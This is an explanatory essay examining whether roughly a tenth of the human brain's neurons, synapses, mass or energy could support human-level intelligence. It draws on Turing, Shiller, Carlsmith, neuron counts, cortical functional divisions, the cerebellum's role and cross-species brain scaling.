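# Could a tenth of the brain be enough for human-level intelligence?

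## What is being claimed, and what "a tenth" could measure

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms. It regulates and moves the body, interprets sensory input, and thinks. Some writers on artificial intelligence and the mind argue that a system with roughly a tenth of what the brain contains could reach human-level intelligence, because much of the brain serves the body and the senses, and part of the rest duplicates work. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing in the late 1940s, and it appears again in recent estimates of how many digital minds the world's computers could run.

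The claim concerns how small a human-level mind could be. It is unrelated to the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. The neurologist John Henley says in Scientific American's *Do People Only Use 10 Percent of Their Brains?* that a person uses all of the brain over a day. The claim still needs to specify what "a tenth" measures and what that tenth would be enough for.

### Parts and units

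A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to a synapse, a junction through which one neuron affects another. Synapses vary in strength, and learning changes how strong they are. People who compare brains with computers therefore tend to estimate the brain's memory by counting synapses, and its speed by counting the spikes that arrive at them.

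The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the cerebral hemispheres and is central to perception, language and reasoning. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired AI, credits the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, with abstract reasoning, and assigns emotion and automatic bodily functions to structures beneath it. These include the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord and maintains breathing and heartbeat. The cerebellum, behind the brainstem, holds most of the brain's neurons and is best known for helping to coordinate movement.

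Computing power is usually measured in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. Neurons don't do this kind of arithmetic, so a FLOP/s figure for a brain is the amount of arithmetic a computer would have to do each second to reproduce some aspect of the brain. The figure depends on which aspect one wants to reproduce.

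Rough whole-brain values exist for every measure that "a tenth" might refer to. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, gives 86 billion neurons. *Autonomous robots and the SP theory of intelligence* (2014) cites a power consumption of 20 watts and a lower estimate of 12.6 watts. The figures below for synapses, storage and speed come from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which compares the computing capacity of civilisations with that of the brain. In the table, 10^15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, or one order of magnitude.

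| Measure | Whole human brain | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | about 1.4 kg | 140 g |
| Neurons | 86 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Synapses in the cortex | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Power | about 20 watts | 2 watts |
| Storage | about 10^15 bytes | 10^14 bytes |
| Speed | 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second | 10^14 to 10^16 |

The range of speed estimates in the last row is a problem for the claim. A tenth of the high estimate is ten times the whole of the low one, so two people could agree on "a tenth" and mean computers whose speeds differ by a factor of a hundred.

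The measures can also give different fractions for the same change. Removing the cerebellum takes away most of the neurons but only about a tenth of the mass. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) considered replacing blocks of 1,000 neurons with efficient, equivalent code. He thought this might cut the required speed to a thousandth, but he expected it to cut memory by "at least one order of magnitude", which means to a tenth or less.

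A tenth of the brain's computation would not necessarily take a tenth of its energy. Shiller lists Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 700 watts. A twentieth of that chip would supply a tenth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Shiller assumes for a brain, but it would draw about 35 watts, more than the whole brain uses.

### Three targets

How much of the brain could be left out also depends on what the smaller system is for. If the aim is to preserve a particular person's mind in a computer, the usual proposal is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. The level of detail is the finest biological feature the model represents, such as spikes, ion channels or molecules. Little of the brain looks dispensable for this purpose, because the way someone walks and the faces they remember are part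 of who they are, whether or not they contribute to intelligence. Nobody yet knows which level of detail would be enough. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for the computing power needed, taken from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and a tenfold reduction is small compared with that range.

A system might instead have to match the full range of human abilities without being anyone in particular. This is called performance matching, and it means doing the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, whether or not the system works the same way inside. Joe Carlsmith used this target in a 2020 report for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's summary, *New report on how much computational power it takes*, Carlsmith looked for a FLOP/s budget that would be enough for any cognitive task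 the human brain can perform. If those tasks include recognising a face or catching a ball, then the tissue for vision and movement control has to stay, and only the tissue that keeps the body running can clearly be left out.

Intellectual work alone is a much narrower target, covering reasoning, mathematics, conversation and whatever else a person could do by exchanging text. Doing this with far less brain tissue starts to look plausible, but critics doubt that intellectual work can be separated from the brain's other functions. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists among the fallacies of AI research the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and separable from the rest of the body, and quotes the neuroscientist Don Tucker: "There are no brain parts for disembodied cognition." If Tucker is right, the tissue that serves perception and action also serves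 thought, so nobody can remove one and keep the other. This is a strong argument against cutting up a human brain but a weaker one against a machine, because even if human reasoning grew out of perception and movement, other reasoners might not have to be built that way.

### Turing's estimate

The main parts of the argument existed by 1947. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) told the London Mathematical Society that the brain's memory probably holds on the order of 10^10 bits. He supposed that most of this capacity was used for remembering visual impressions and in "other comparatively wasteful ways". He hoped that a few million bits would allow real progress, especially in a limited field such as chess. That is less than a thousandth of his estimate of the brain's capacity, but the goal was well short of human-level intelligence.

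Turing's report the following year, *Intelligent Machinery*, explained why one might leave the body out. An engineer could take a whole man and replace every part with machinery, using cameras for the eyes and wheels for the legs. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to make a thinking machine, but far too slow and impracticable. He proposed to see what could be done with a "brain" more or less without a body, and picked subjects that need little contact with the world, such as chess and cryptography. The report also distinguished the definite nerve circuits that control respiration, sneezing and the tracking of moving objects with the eyes from large parts of the cortex, which have no fixed function at birth and acquire one through training. Defenders of the tenth still use this distinction.

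The figure of a tenth can be derived from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw it as a merit of the game that it draws a fairly sharp line between a man's physical and intellectual capacities. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing inclined to the lower values and believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher types of thinking, with most of the rest probably holding visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if satisfactory play took more than 10^9 bits, a tenth of the lowest estimate, "at any rate against a blind man". A machine without visual memories would not stand out next to a blind competitor.

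Turing's allowance of 10^9 bits is a tenth of his low estimate of the brain's capacity, 10^10 bits, but only a millionth of his high estimate, 10^15 bits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives a storage figure of 10^15 bytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits, which is above Turing's range and would make his allowance about one part in eight million. His tenth therefore depends on an estimate of the brain's capacity far lower than the newer one.

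The tenth also refers only to storage. Turing thought that machines probably needed no increase in speed, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He did not calculate the 10^9 figure, though he noted for comparison that the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica holds twice as much, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He forecast only that in about fifty years, with a machine of that size, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* treats the number as the storage for "a limited simulation of intelligence", which is much less than everything an intellectual worker does.

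### Later figures

The closest modern match is Shiller's report for the research group Rethink Priorities, which estimates how many digital minds may exist by 2050. Shiller starts with Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a whole human brain and suggests that counting only the parts involved in the basic requirements of mindedness "might cut the size down by an order of magnitude – possibly more", to 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s. A table in the report lists the higher value, 10^14, as "cognitive brain".

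Shiller offers several reasons. Large parts of the brain maintain the body and organise sensory and motor processing. The cerebellum contains a large fraction of the brain's neurons but, in Shiller's view, is largely irrelevant to mindedness. People born with a single hemisphere can function normally. A person could probably get along with a fairly small number of well-chosen neurons, with some loss of coordination, perception and bodily regulation.

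No calculation connects these reasons to the factor of ten. A rough one would start from the cerebellum, which has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. Leaving it out and halving the remainder to allow for the single hemisphere gives a tenth of the neurons. But Shiller's figure is in FLOP/s, and the computation required depends more on synapses and spikes than on the number of neurons, so a tenth of the neurons doesn't imply a tenth of the FLOP/s. The neighbouring entries in the table are no more reliable. A mouse's whole brain is listed at 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, not far below the human "cognitive brain", but scaling the human figure down by neuron count, as the text does, gives 10^12 for a mouse.

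Shiller's target also differs slightly from intellectual work. The report's list of traits that make a system minded includes stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to navigate a physical or digital environment. A system doesn't need all of them, but navigation uses some of the abilities that the smaller brain is supposed to lack.

Other authors expect quite different reductions. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that Ray Kurzweil put the emulation of a brain at 10^19 calculations per second and the functional equivalent of all its regions at 10^16, a thousandth as many. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) treats the brain only as proof that a system so efficient can exist. Sandberg writes that the same mental tasks might need far less, perhaps only some of the higher-level representations and not the billions of neural firings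 beneath them, but that nobody can say until someone understands intelligence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) finds good arguments both for requirements much higher than the brain's computation and for much lower ones, and represents the ratio as a probability distribution. Only Turing and Shiller give figures near a tenth, and neither derives the figure.

### The estimate as a product

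Since the tenth has no derivation of its own, the way to test it is to write down what a derivation would need:

minimum = whole brain × share × (1 / redundancy) × (1 / gain)

"Whole brain" means the total in the chosen measure. For neurons or mass, that total is a count or a weight. For FLOP/s, it is itself an estimate of the computing power needed to reproduce the brain, and it is uncertain because it is unclear how much detail the reproduction would need.

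The share is the fraction of that total that serves the target abilities. It falls as the target narrows, from nearly 1 for a particular person's mind to perhaps much less for intellectual work. Mitchell's objection amounts to saying that the share stays high even for intellectual work.

Redundancy means tissue that the brain could lose with little drop in performance because other tissue does the same work. A redundancy value of 2 means that half of the relevant tissue would be enough, and a value of 1 means that none is spare.

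The gain compares the computation needed to do a job the brain's way with the computation needed by a better method. It need not exceed 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's figure for the brain and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is known to be highly efficient. Its central estimate is roughly thirty times Carlsmith's, which corresponds to a gain of about one-thirtieth.

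Many combinations of values make this product a tenth. A share of 40% with a redundancy of 2 and a gain of 2 gives 0.4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.1. So does a share of one half with fivefold redundancy and no gain. But a share of a tenth combined with *GATE*'s penalty gives three whole brains, so an anatomical share of a tenth is not enough to defend the claim.

The factors overlap, and multiplying them carelessly counts one saving twice. Bostrom's paper shows how easily this can happen. Bostrom multiplied the number of neurons by synapses per neuron, signalling rate and bits per signal to get about 10^17 operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached 10^14 by scaling up from the computation that robot vision needs to do the retina's work. Bostrom first describes the thousandfold gap as redundancy in the brain, and a few paragraphs later as the benefit of simulating 1,000-neuron blocks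 efficiently. Either description is reasonable, but someone who entered a thousand under both redundancy and gain would arrive at 10^11, a thousand times below Moravec's estimate.

The starting total can also include an efficiency gain already. One of the four methods in Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving takes a portion of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximate and scales up from there. A whole-brain figure from that method includes the gain, so dividing by it again would count it twice. Shiller's hemisphere argument conflates two other questions. People who manage with one hemisphere are evidence of redundancy, or of the brain's ability to reorganise, but they are weak evidence about what share of an ordinary brain serves thought.

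Vision may be the easiest saving to count twice. Turing considered it unnecessary for the game, which lowers the share of the brain that is needed. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* notes that efficient algorithms already perform tasks that occupy much of the brain, including the work of the visual areas, which raises the gain from better algorithms. But a machine that does not need to see saves nothing by seeing more efficiently. Anyone multiplying the factors therefore has to measure redundancy only in the tissue included in the share, and the gain only on what remains after the redundant tissue is also removed.

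## How the brain's tissue divides between thought, perception, movement and bodily regulation

Until 2009 nobody had directly counted the neurons in a whole human brain. Textbooks said it had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes an informal survey in which most senior neuroscientists thought these numbers were well established, though none of them could name the original study. The direct count found 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. Herculano-Houzel suggests that the old ratio, which made neurons about a tenth of the brain's cells, may have helped spread the myth that people use only 10% of their brains.

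The count also showed that the brain's neurons are distributed very differently from its mass. The cortex and the white matter beneath it make up 82% of the brain's mass but contain only 19% of its neurons. The cerebellum makes up 10% of the mass and contains 80% of the neurons. Synapses and energy use are distributed differently from both neurons and mass.

### How reliable the counts are

In the counting method, called the isotropic fractionator, a researcher cuts the brain into a few large parts and dissolves each one in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei floating in the liquid. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly, so the researcher can count those in a small sample and scale up to the whole part. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which used the method on carnivores, describes the two stains used. One marks every nucleus, and the other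 marks a protein that nearly all neurons have in their nuclei, so comparing the two gives the fraction of cells that are neurons.

Some neurons lack the protein, and rough handling can rupture nuclei and lower the count. The method also can't be used on very small regions, because someone first has to cut the region out exactly (*Total Number Is Important*). A larger problem is that researchers have counted so few brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out that the famous figure of 86 billion neurons is the average for four men's brains, with counts from 79 to 95 billion. With such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same method on the brains of five older women and got an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two samples differed in age, sex and brain weight, but Goriely found no convincing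 explanation for the gap.

The main rival method is stereology, in which researchers count cells in carefully sampled slices and estimate the total. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, give an average of 19 billion neurons in the neocortex for women and 23 billion for men, with a range of 14.7 to 32 billion across individuals. For the cerebellum in men, they give 109 billion granule cells, the tiny neurons that make up nearly all of its neuron count. These totals are far higher than those from dissolved brains. The difference may not come from the methods, since *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* found that they gave matching results for the visual cortex of a single chimpanzee.

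The cortex's share of the brain's neurons differs less between counting methods than the total does. Counts from dissolved brains give 16 billion of 86 billion neurons in the cortex, or 19%. The stereological figures for men give 23 billion of roughly 132 billion, or 17%. An argument about shares can therefore hold despite a large error in the total, provided that it doesn't mix counts from different methods.

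### Tissue that keeps the body running

The structures that control breathing, heartbeat, temperature, hunger and hormones are mostly in the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region above it. Researchers who count brain cells usually group these structures with everything else outside the cortex and cerebellum. In humans, the whole group has about 690 million neurons, or 0.8% of the brain's total, according to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014). It makes up 7.8% of the brain's mass, or about 120 grams, according to *Distribution of neurons in adult brain*, an entry in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements.

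Even these figures overstate the share of the brain that regulates the body, because the group includes the thalamus, which passes signals to and from the cortex, and the basal ganglia, which help to select actions and learn from rewards. A mind that only reasoned and conversed would probably still need something that does the same work. The hypothalamus weighs only about four grams, or 0.3% of the brain. Some areas of the cortex also monitor and adjust the state of the body, but nothing in the anatomy suggests that regulation takes up most of the brain.

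The regulating structures have also come to hold a smaller share of the brain's neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues infer that early mammals had about two neurons in the cortex and eight in the cerebellum for each one in the rest of the brain. The rest therefore had about one neuron in 11, compared with about one in 125 in humans.

Removing everything that only keeps the body alive would therefore reduce the brain's mass by less than 8% and its neuron count by less than 1%. Nearly all of the reduction Shiller expects from leaving out the body and the senses must come from removing sensation and movement, which are much harder to separate from thought than breathing is.

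### One hemisphere's cortex, measured four ways

Shiller's reasons suggest that leaving out the cerebellum and one hemisphere would keep roughly a tenth of the brain's neurons. The share is about 9% in the regional counts, because one hemisphere's cortex has half of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, or 8 billion of the brain's 86 billion. The stereological counts for men also give about 9%. This is the most direct way to derive a tenth from anatomy, and the calculation is correct for neurons.

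The same tissue makes up a much larger fraction of the brain's mass. Half of the cortex's 1,233 grams is 617 grams, or 41% of a 1,508-gram brain. Much of that is white matter, the insulated fibres that carry signals between areas. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives the neocortex a surface of 190,000 square millimetres and a thickness of 2.5 millimetres, which comes to about 475 grams of grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. Half of this is about a sixth of the brain, but that figure leaves out the white matter that areas of cortex need to work together.

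Nobody has counted the brain's synapses directly, so their shares have to be estimated from densities and averages. Lennie's density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, multiplied by the volume of the cortex, gives about 330 trillion. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* cites a lower figure of about 100 trillion dendritic spines in the human cortex. Spines are small outgrowths on a neuron's branches where most excitatory synapses form.

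The cerebellum has far fewer synapses per neuron than the cerebral cortex. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* reports that each granule cell receives only four or five excitatory synapses, whereas the average cortical neuron makes 17,500 by Lennie's figures. At that rate, 69 billion granule cells receive about 0.3 trillion. Most of the cerebellum's synapses are on its Purkinje cells, large neurons that collect signals from enormous numbers of granule cells and provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex. Humans have an estimated 15 to 28 million Purkinje cells. In rats, *Differential synapse density between Purkinje cell dendritic spine and parallel fiber varicosity* found roughly 190,000 to 305,000 synapses on each one. If the rat figures hold for humans, the Purkinje cells have between 3 and 9 trillion synapses.

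The rest of the brain adds 4 to 12 trillion synapses, on the rough assumption that each neuron there has as many as a cortical neuron. One hemisphere's cortex then has 44% to 48% of the brain's synapses. The weakest part of this calculation is its use of rat data for Purkinje cells, which are larger in humans. But even if 28 million Purkinje cells had a million synapses each, the hemisphere's share would be about 38% on the lower cortical count.

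The cortex's share is intermediate when measured by energy use. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, estimated that the whole human brain uses 468 micromoles of glucose a minute. Multiplying the number of cortical neurons by an average energy use per neuron taken from several species gives 240 micromoles a minute for the cortex, or 51% of the total. The same calculation gives about 60 for the cerebellum, or 13%, because a cortical neuron uses nearly 20 times as much energy as a cerebellar one. Lennie used brain scans and the volume of the neocortex to estimate that the neocortex uses 44% of the brain's energy. By these estimates, the cortex of one hemisphere would use half as much, or 22% to 26% of the brain's energy.

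| Measure | Cortex | Cerebellum | Rest of brain | Cortex of one hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 19% | 80% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Mass, with white matter | 82% | 10% | 8% | 41% |
| Synapses (rough) | 88–96% | 1–8% | about 4% | 44–48% |
| Energy | 44–51% | about 13% | 36–43%, with white matter | 22–26% |

White matter counts as part of the cortex in the mass row but not in the energy row. According to Karbowski (2007), *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, white matter uses about a third as much energy per gram as grey matter, so including the hemispheres' white matter would raise the cortex's share of energy use by several percentage points.

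The fraction ranges from 9% to nearly half, although every row covers the same tissue. The synapse row is the better guide for an estimate in FLOP/s, and in that row, leaving out the cerebellum and one hemisphere removes only a little over half of the total.

Giving more weight to busier tissue, on the grounds that an idle synapse does no computing, doesn't obviously help the case for a tenth. Most synapses in the cerebellum receive their signals from granule cells, which *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* describes as usually active only briefly after a stimulus. Energy use is a rough guide to activity, and one hemisphere's cortex still accounts for about a quarter of the brain's energy use.

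Lennie calculated that energy limits how much of the cortex can be very active at once, but this doesn't mean that a much smaller brain would be enough. A spike uses so much energy that cortical neurons can average only 0.16 spikes per second. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, only about one cortical neuron in 312 can send one at any moment. The other neurons aren't necessarily spare, because different tasks use different neurons, and a scheme that represents each thing with a few active cells needs many cells in total.

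### Dividing the cortex by function

If the cortex has most of the synapses, we need to know how much of it serves the abilities that intellectual work requires. Estimates for vision vary widely because many areas combine sight with memory, attention or the control of action. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) puts the visual cortex at 18% of the neocortex, while other rough estimates reach 27% or 30%. Hearing takes up about 7% or 8%.

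The occipital lobe's share of the cortex also depends on what is measured. This lobe, at the back of the head, is almost entirely visual. According to Walløe and colleagues' figures for men, it contains 19% of the neocortex's neurons. It has only about 12% of the grey matter's volume, because its neurons are packed much more densely than those in the frontal lobe. Karbowski treats the density of synapses as roughly constant throughout grey matter. If that is right, removing the occipital lobe would eliminate about 12% of the cortex's synapses, not 19%.

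The motor cortex has about 1.3 billion neurons, or about 6% of the neocortex. The main area for touch is a strip alongside it of roughly similar size, so another 6% is a reasonable guess. With that guess, vision, hearing, touch and movement add up to about 38% to 50% of the cortex.

The remaining half to three-fifths is mostly association cortex, which combines information from several senses and supports planning, language and abstract thought. Its largest part is the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Walløe and colleagues subtract the motor cortex from the frontal lobe and get about 6.5 billion neurons, close to a third of the neocortex's total. This somewhat overestimates the prefrontal count because it includes the areas that prepare movements.

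Language seems to need much less. The two areas traditionally associated with it, Broca's and Wernicke's, cover about three of the fifty or so areas on a standard map of the cortex. That would be 6% if the areas were all the same size, but their sizes vary. Byrnes considers a broader category and guesses that at least about 10% of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge found in a large language model, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about celebrities. Neither figure covers everything conversation requires, because people also use memory, planning and an understanding of the listener when they talk.

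Keeping only the association cortex of both hemispheres would also leave about a tenth of the brain's neurons. It contains half to three-fifths of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, which is 8 to 10 billion, or 9% to 11% of the brain's total. But the same tissue has roughly 44% to 57% of the brain's synapses and uses 22% to 31% of its energy. Byrnes expects a similar saving from dropping processing that a reasoning machine wouldn't need, such as smell: "probably a factor of 2 or something, not orders of magnitude."

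### Whether the senses can be subtracted

There is good evidence that at least some thinking uses sensory tissue, although these sums count visual areas as serving only sight. When people picture an object with their eyes closed, scans often show activity in the early visual cortex, the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes. Disrupting this area with magnetic pulses can also slow people's answers to questions about an imagined picture.

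It is less clear how much reasoning depends on the visual cortex. Some people report that they can't form mental images at all, yet they reason, plan and hold demanding jobs. Adults whose strokes destroy the visual cortex on both sides become blind, but they usually keep their language and general reasoning if the damage goes no further. Imagery may be one of several ways to solve a problem.

Blind people show that human-level intelligence doesn't need sight, but not that it can do without the visual cortex. Turing's example of a blind competitor therefore doesn't justify subtracting the visual cortex from the tissue that intelligence needs. In people blind from birth, this region responds to Braille and speech. Disrupting it with magnetic pulses can make them misread Braille or choose the wrong word, so the tissue has taken on other work, some of it linguistic.

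This reuse makes it difficult to assign a fixed share of the cortex to thought. What an area does depends partly on the signals it receives while the brain develops, much as Turing suggested. The 18% to 30% assigned to vision describes a sighted person's cortex. As an estimate of what a reasoning system might leave out, it could be too high, since thinking uses some of that tissue. It could also be about right, if a blind person's brain uses the extra tissue only because it is available.

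Energy measurements don't settle whether the visual cortex also does other mental work. Lennie cites scans in which it used about 50% more glucose when people watched a flickering pattern than when they had their eyes closed or sat in the dark. With little to see, it still used about two-thirds as much energy as it did when people watched the pattern. Other mental work needn't explain this, because in Lennie's energy budget most of the energy goes to maintaining cells and their resting voltages, which a visual area would need even when idle.

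If we count only the tissue needed for intellectual work, the evidence supports excluding some sensory cortex but not all of it. Tucker's claim that the brain has no parts for disembodied cognition goes too far if it means that reasoning fails whenever a sensory area is lost. But it is right as a warning against assuming that each area on a functional map works independently.

### What the cerebellum is for

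Leaving out the cerebellum, as Shiller would, accounts for most of the reduction in neurons. Byrnes suggests that a computer might not need a cerebellum because the whole structure is "a massive workaround" for the slowness of signals between neurons.

Even the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres per second, and thin fibres are far slower. By the time a person's brain learns where a moving hand is, the hand has already moved. A system that learned to predict such signals could supply them early, which would make movements smoother. Computer chips send signals millions of times faster, so a machine might get the same benefit without a predictor. Byrnes says the cerebellum has half of the brain's neurons. Counts put the share at 80%, but the argument doesn't depend on the number.

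The older view of the cerebellum as an organ of movement has some clear support. Its anterior lobe deals mainly with posture, muscle tone and walking. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total, and found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. They suggest that the extra cerebellar neurons may be related to specialised sensation and movement. Elephants don't reason at a human level despite having about 251 billion neurons in the cerebellum.

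But the human cerebellum contributes to thought and emotion as well as movement. Its inputs represent "almost every kind of information processed by the central nervous system", according to *Modulation, Plasticity and Pathophysiology of the Parallel Fiber-Purkinje Cell Synapse*. Brain scans link large parts of it to the association cortex. Damage to its posterior lobe can impair planning, word-finding, spatial reasoning and the control of emotion, a combination neurologists recognise as a distinct syndrome. Mammal species with more neurons in the cortex also tend to have more in the cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel thinks cognitive ability depends on both the cortex and the cerebellar circuits that interact with the relevant cortical areas.

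None of this evidence refutes Byrnes. If the cerebellum speeds up the cortex's internal signals as well as its commands to muscles, then losing it should impair thought, but a computer with fast signals still wouldn't need one. The two sides disagree only if the cerebellum does something for thought besides saving time, such as storing knowledge that the cortex lacks or learning in a way that the cortex can't. Poor planning after cerebellar damage fits both possibilities, so a better test would be whether patients' errors disappear when they have unlimited time. People born without a cerebellum offer another kind of evidence, because the rest of their brain has had a lifetime to adapt.

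Whether the cerebellum is dispensable matters much less for computing power than its neuron count suggests. Excluding it would remove 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 13% of its energy use and, on the rough figures above, 1% to 8% of its synapses.

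## What brain size across species shows

Comparing species gives another way to estimate how much of the brain serves the body. Larger mammals have larger brains, but they aren't reliably more intelligent. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives the example of cows, which are no more intelligent than mice despite having brains more than 100 times as large. The traditional explanation is that a bigger body needs more brain to run it, because it has more skin to monitor, larger retinas and more muscle fibres to control. If that is right, a mind without a body could manage with less brain.

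### The encephalization quotient

Across species, brain mass increases more slowly than body mass. For a century biologists have described this relation with a power law, brain = a × body^b, where b is less than 1. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) reports that theorists expected b to be about 0.67 if brain mass increases in proportion to the body's surface area, and about 0.75 if the brain's energy needs determine how it scales.

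Harry Jerison used the first of these exponents in the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for its body size. With both masses in grams:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

A 65-kilogram person has an expected brain mass of 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 194 grams. The actual mass is about 1,400 grams, so the quotient is 7.2. For a three-tonne elephant, the expected mass is about 2,500 grams. *Aging*, a review of what elephants can teach researchers about growing old, gives an average adult brain mass of around 5 kilograms, so the quotient is 2.0. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* lists chimpanzees at 2.2 to 2.5, cats at 1.1 and sheep at 0.6.

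The quotient is based on the idea that a body of a given size needs a baseline amount of brain to maintain it, and that any brain beyond the baseline is available for cognition (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026, *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*).

Taken literally, this reasoning doesn't support a tenth. The human baseline of 194 grams is 14% of the brain, so removing the body would eliminate the need for only about a seventh of the tissue. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the baseline is the whole brain of an average mammal, which also remembers places and chooses between foods. But the other six-sevenths includes human eyesight and control of the hands, so the quotient doesn't show that all of it serves thought.

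Elephants are also a problem for the idea of spare brain mass. An elephant has about 2,500 grams above its baseline, and a person has about 1,200. If each spare gram added the same amount of intelligence, elephants would be well ahead of people. Dividing brain mass by the baseline ranks humans first, but if the baseline is the mass needed for the body's upkeep, it should be subtracted.

The baseline is uncertain. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, analysed 4,679 species, from insects to whales, and found that the relation between brain and body mass curves even on logarithmic scales. A straight line predicts a 12-kilogram brain for a sperm whale, and the curve predicts 7 kilograms. The real brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms, so the whale's quotient is 0.65 or 1.1, depending on the baseline. Baker and colleagues trace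 the curve to differences within species. In larger species, brain mass tends to rise less with body mass from one individual to another. Why this happens is still unclear. Venditti and colleagues had earlier tested whether the efficiency of the brain's wiring or the body's resting metabolic rate explained the curve in mammals, and neither did.

### Whether bodies use up brains

The areas that control the body don't seem to take up more of the brain in larger animals, as we would expect if larger bodies were harder to control. Changizi (2010), in *Neuroscientist's Embarrassment*, reports that the main areas for movement and touch grow no faster with body size than a typical area of the cortex does. Neuron counts suggest the same. Most of the tissue for bodily regulation is outside the cortex and cerebellum, and there Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found only 115 times as many neurons in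 humans as in smoky shrews, although humans are several thousand times heavier. In the cortex, they found 1,633 times as many.

Work on robots also suggests that controlling a body can take little computation. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) works out how small a controller can be if it takes advantage of the body's physics. The paper cites a two-legged machine that walks down a slope with no controller, because gravity swings its legs. Physical constraints also mean that a moving body produces only a few of its possible sensor readings, and that many sets of commands produce the same movement. A controller can therefore ignore the readings that never occur and needn't distinguish between commands with the same effect.

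They tested this on a simulated insect-like robot with six legs and twelve joints, walking with a tripod gait, which moves three legs at a time. Each joint sensor could take 16 values, which allows 16^12, or about 2.8 × 10^14, combined readings, but 63 of these made up 80% of the readings recorded during the walk. The team also estimated that the controller's choices could change the next reading in 3 independent ways. By their theorem, 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units, the artificial neurons between the sensors and the joints, are then enough. To check this, they trained 100 networks at each size from 1 to 100 hidden units. The target gait covered 20.6 metres in 30 seconds, and the best networks approached that distance at around 65 units.

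The Santa Fe Institute, where Ay is a professor, contrasts these 65 neurons with the 10^14 that it says a traditional approach would need. The comparison isn't very informative, because the larger number is for a controller that can respond in any way to any sensor reading, which no walking robot needs. The paper's own formula for such a controller gives an even larger number, about 4 × 10^28. The networks also had a narrow task, which was to reproduce one gait that a set of timed oscillations could already produce without sensing. They didn't have to choose a route or learn a new movement.

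If controlling a body takes little computation, an engineer might replace the brain's motor tissue with something much smaller, which supports the case for a small machine. But it also weakens the case that intelligence needs only a small share of the brain. Body control then doesn't explain the elephant's 5-kilogram brain, and a mind without a body would need only slightly less computation than one with a body.

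The sensory explanation has some support. According to *Open questions in marine mammal sensory research*, a larger body surface should supply more information about touch, and touch takes up large parts of the brain in manatees and their relatives. A forum post, *Are big brains for processing sensory input?*, argues that a blue whale's huge brain must process sensation because the animal has little need for fine movement or intelligence. The post suggests that people might be able to trade some sensory resolution for general cognitive power. It cites the elephant's sense of smell and giant cerebellum as support, but the cortex that processes smell is not in the cerebellum.

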